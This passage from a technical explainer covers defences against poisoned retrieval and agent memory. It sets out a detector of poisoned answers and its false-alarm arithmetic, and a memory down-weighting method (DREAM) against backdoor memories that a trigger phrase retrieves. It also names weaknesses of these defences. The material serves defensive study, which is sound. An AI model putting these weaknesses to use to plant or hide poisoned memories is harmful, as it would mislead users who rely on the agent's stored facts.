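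They then trained a second, smaller network to place cases of the same kind close together, using a triplet loss like Reimers and Gurevych's. To check a new answer, the network finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label. On Natural Questions, this detected 98.2% to 99.4% of the poisoned answers from five language models and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of the correct ones. A false alarm rejects a correct answer but doesn't remove any stored text, because the method leaves the retrieved texts alone.

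A low rate of false alarms can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of poisoned answers and flags 1% of honest ones. The share of flagged answers that are really poisoned is

(0.001 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.089

so about ten out of eleven warnings would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to every filter in this section.

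The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models usually don't offer. Tan and colleagues tested open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, of which Llama 3 8B was the newest. Their questions were about public facts, so the signal may partly come from a conflict between the bait and what the model learnt in training. If so, it would be weaker for a false rent, which contradicts nothing the model learnt.

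### Repairing a poisoned memory

If a false note is already in an agent's memory, the program can lower its rank without deleting it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, give every memory a weight w between 0 and 1 and rank by

score = w × cos(q, d)

With a weight of 1, note X scores 0.996. Once its weight falls below 0.917, it drops behind note C and out of the top three. Below 0.822, it also ranks behind D. A legitimate note that loses weight by mistake can regain it later, which wouldn't be possible if the note were deleted.

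The method, called DREAM, chooses which weights to lower by adding a little random noise to every stored vector. If v is a note's vector, ṽ the noisy version and v̄ the average of all vectors in the store, the note's stability is

R = cos(ṽ, v) + S( (cos(ṽ, v) − cos(ṽ, v̄)) / τ ) + e^(2 (cos(ṽ, v) − 1))

where S is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant. Notes with an R well below the store's average become suspects, and their weights shrink over repeated rounds. Notes that have proved useful in past tasks lose weight more slowly.

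Backdoor attacks plant memories that a trigger phrase retrieves. On an agent that works with medical records, the method cut the success of these attacks by over 95%. Liu and colleagues claim less for its protection against ordinary injected memories, which they call "competitive". A-MemGuard, another defence, checks memories for consensus and keeps suspicious ones in a separate store. The method ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard and used 37.7% fewer tokens.

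It is less clear that the stability measure would work with MiniLM. If all vectors have length 1, random noise of equal strength in every direction changes each of them by the same amount on average, so the terms that depend only on cos(ṽ, v) can't separate false notes from true ones. Only the similarity to v̄ still distinguishes notes, and it makes a note look more suspicious the closer it lies to the average of the store. In the rent store with X added, the average points at about 16 degrees. Note A, at 20 degrees, would look most suspicious, while X is 21 degrees from the average. Liu and colleagues may have tested vectors of unequal length, or bait near the average, so this doesn't contradict their results. But anyone using normalised embeddings should first check which notes the method suppresses.

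Lowering the weight of X also leaves at full weight any notes the agent derived from it, such as "the user's housing costs have gone up". To find those notes, the program needs a record of which memories were in the prompt when the agent wrote each one.
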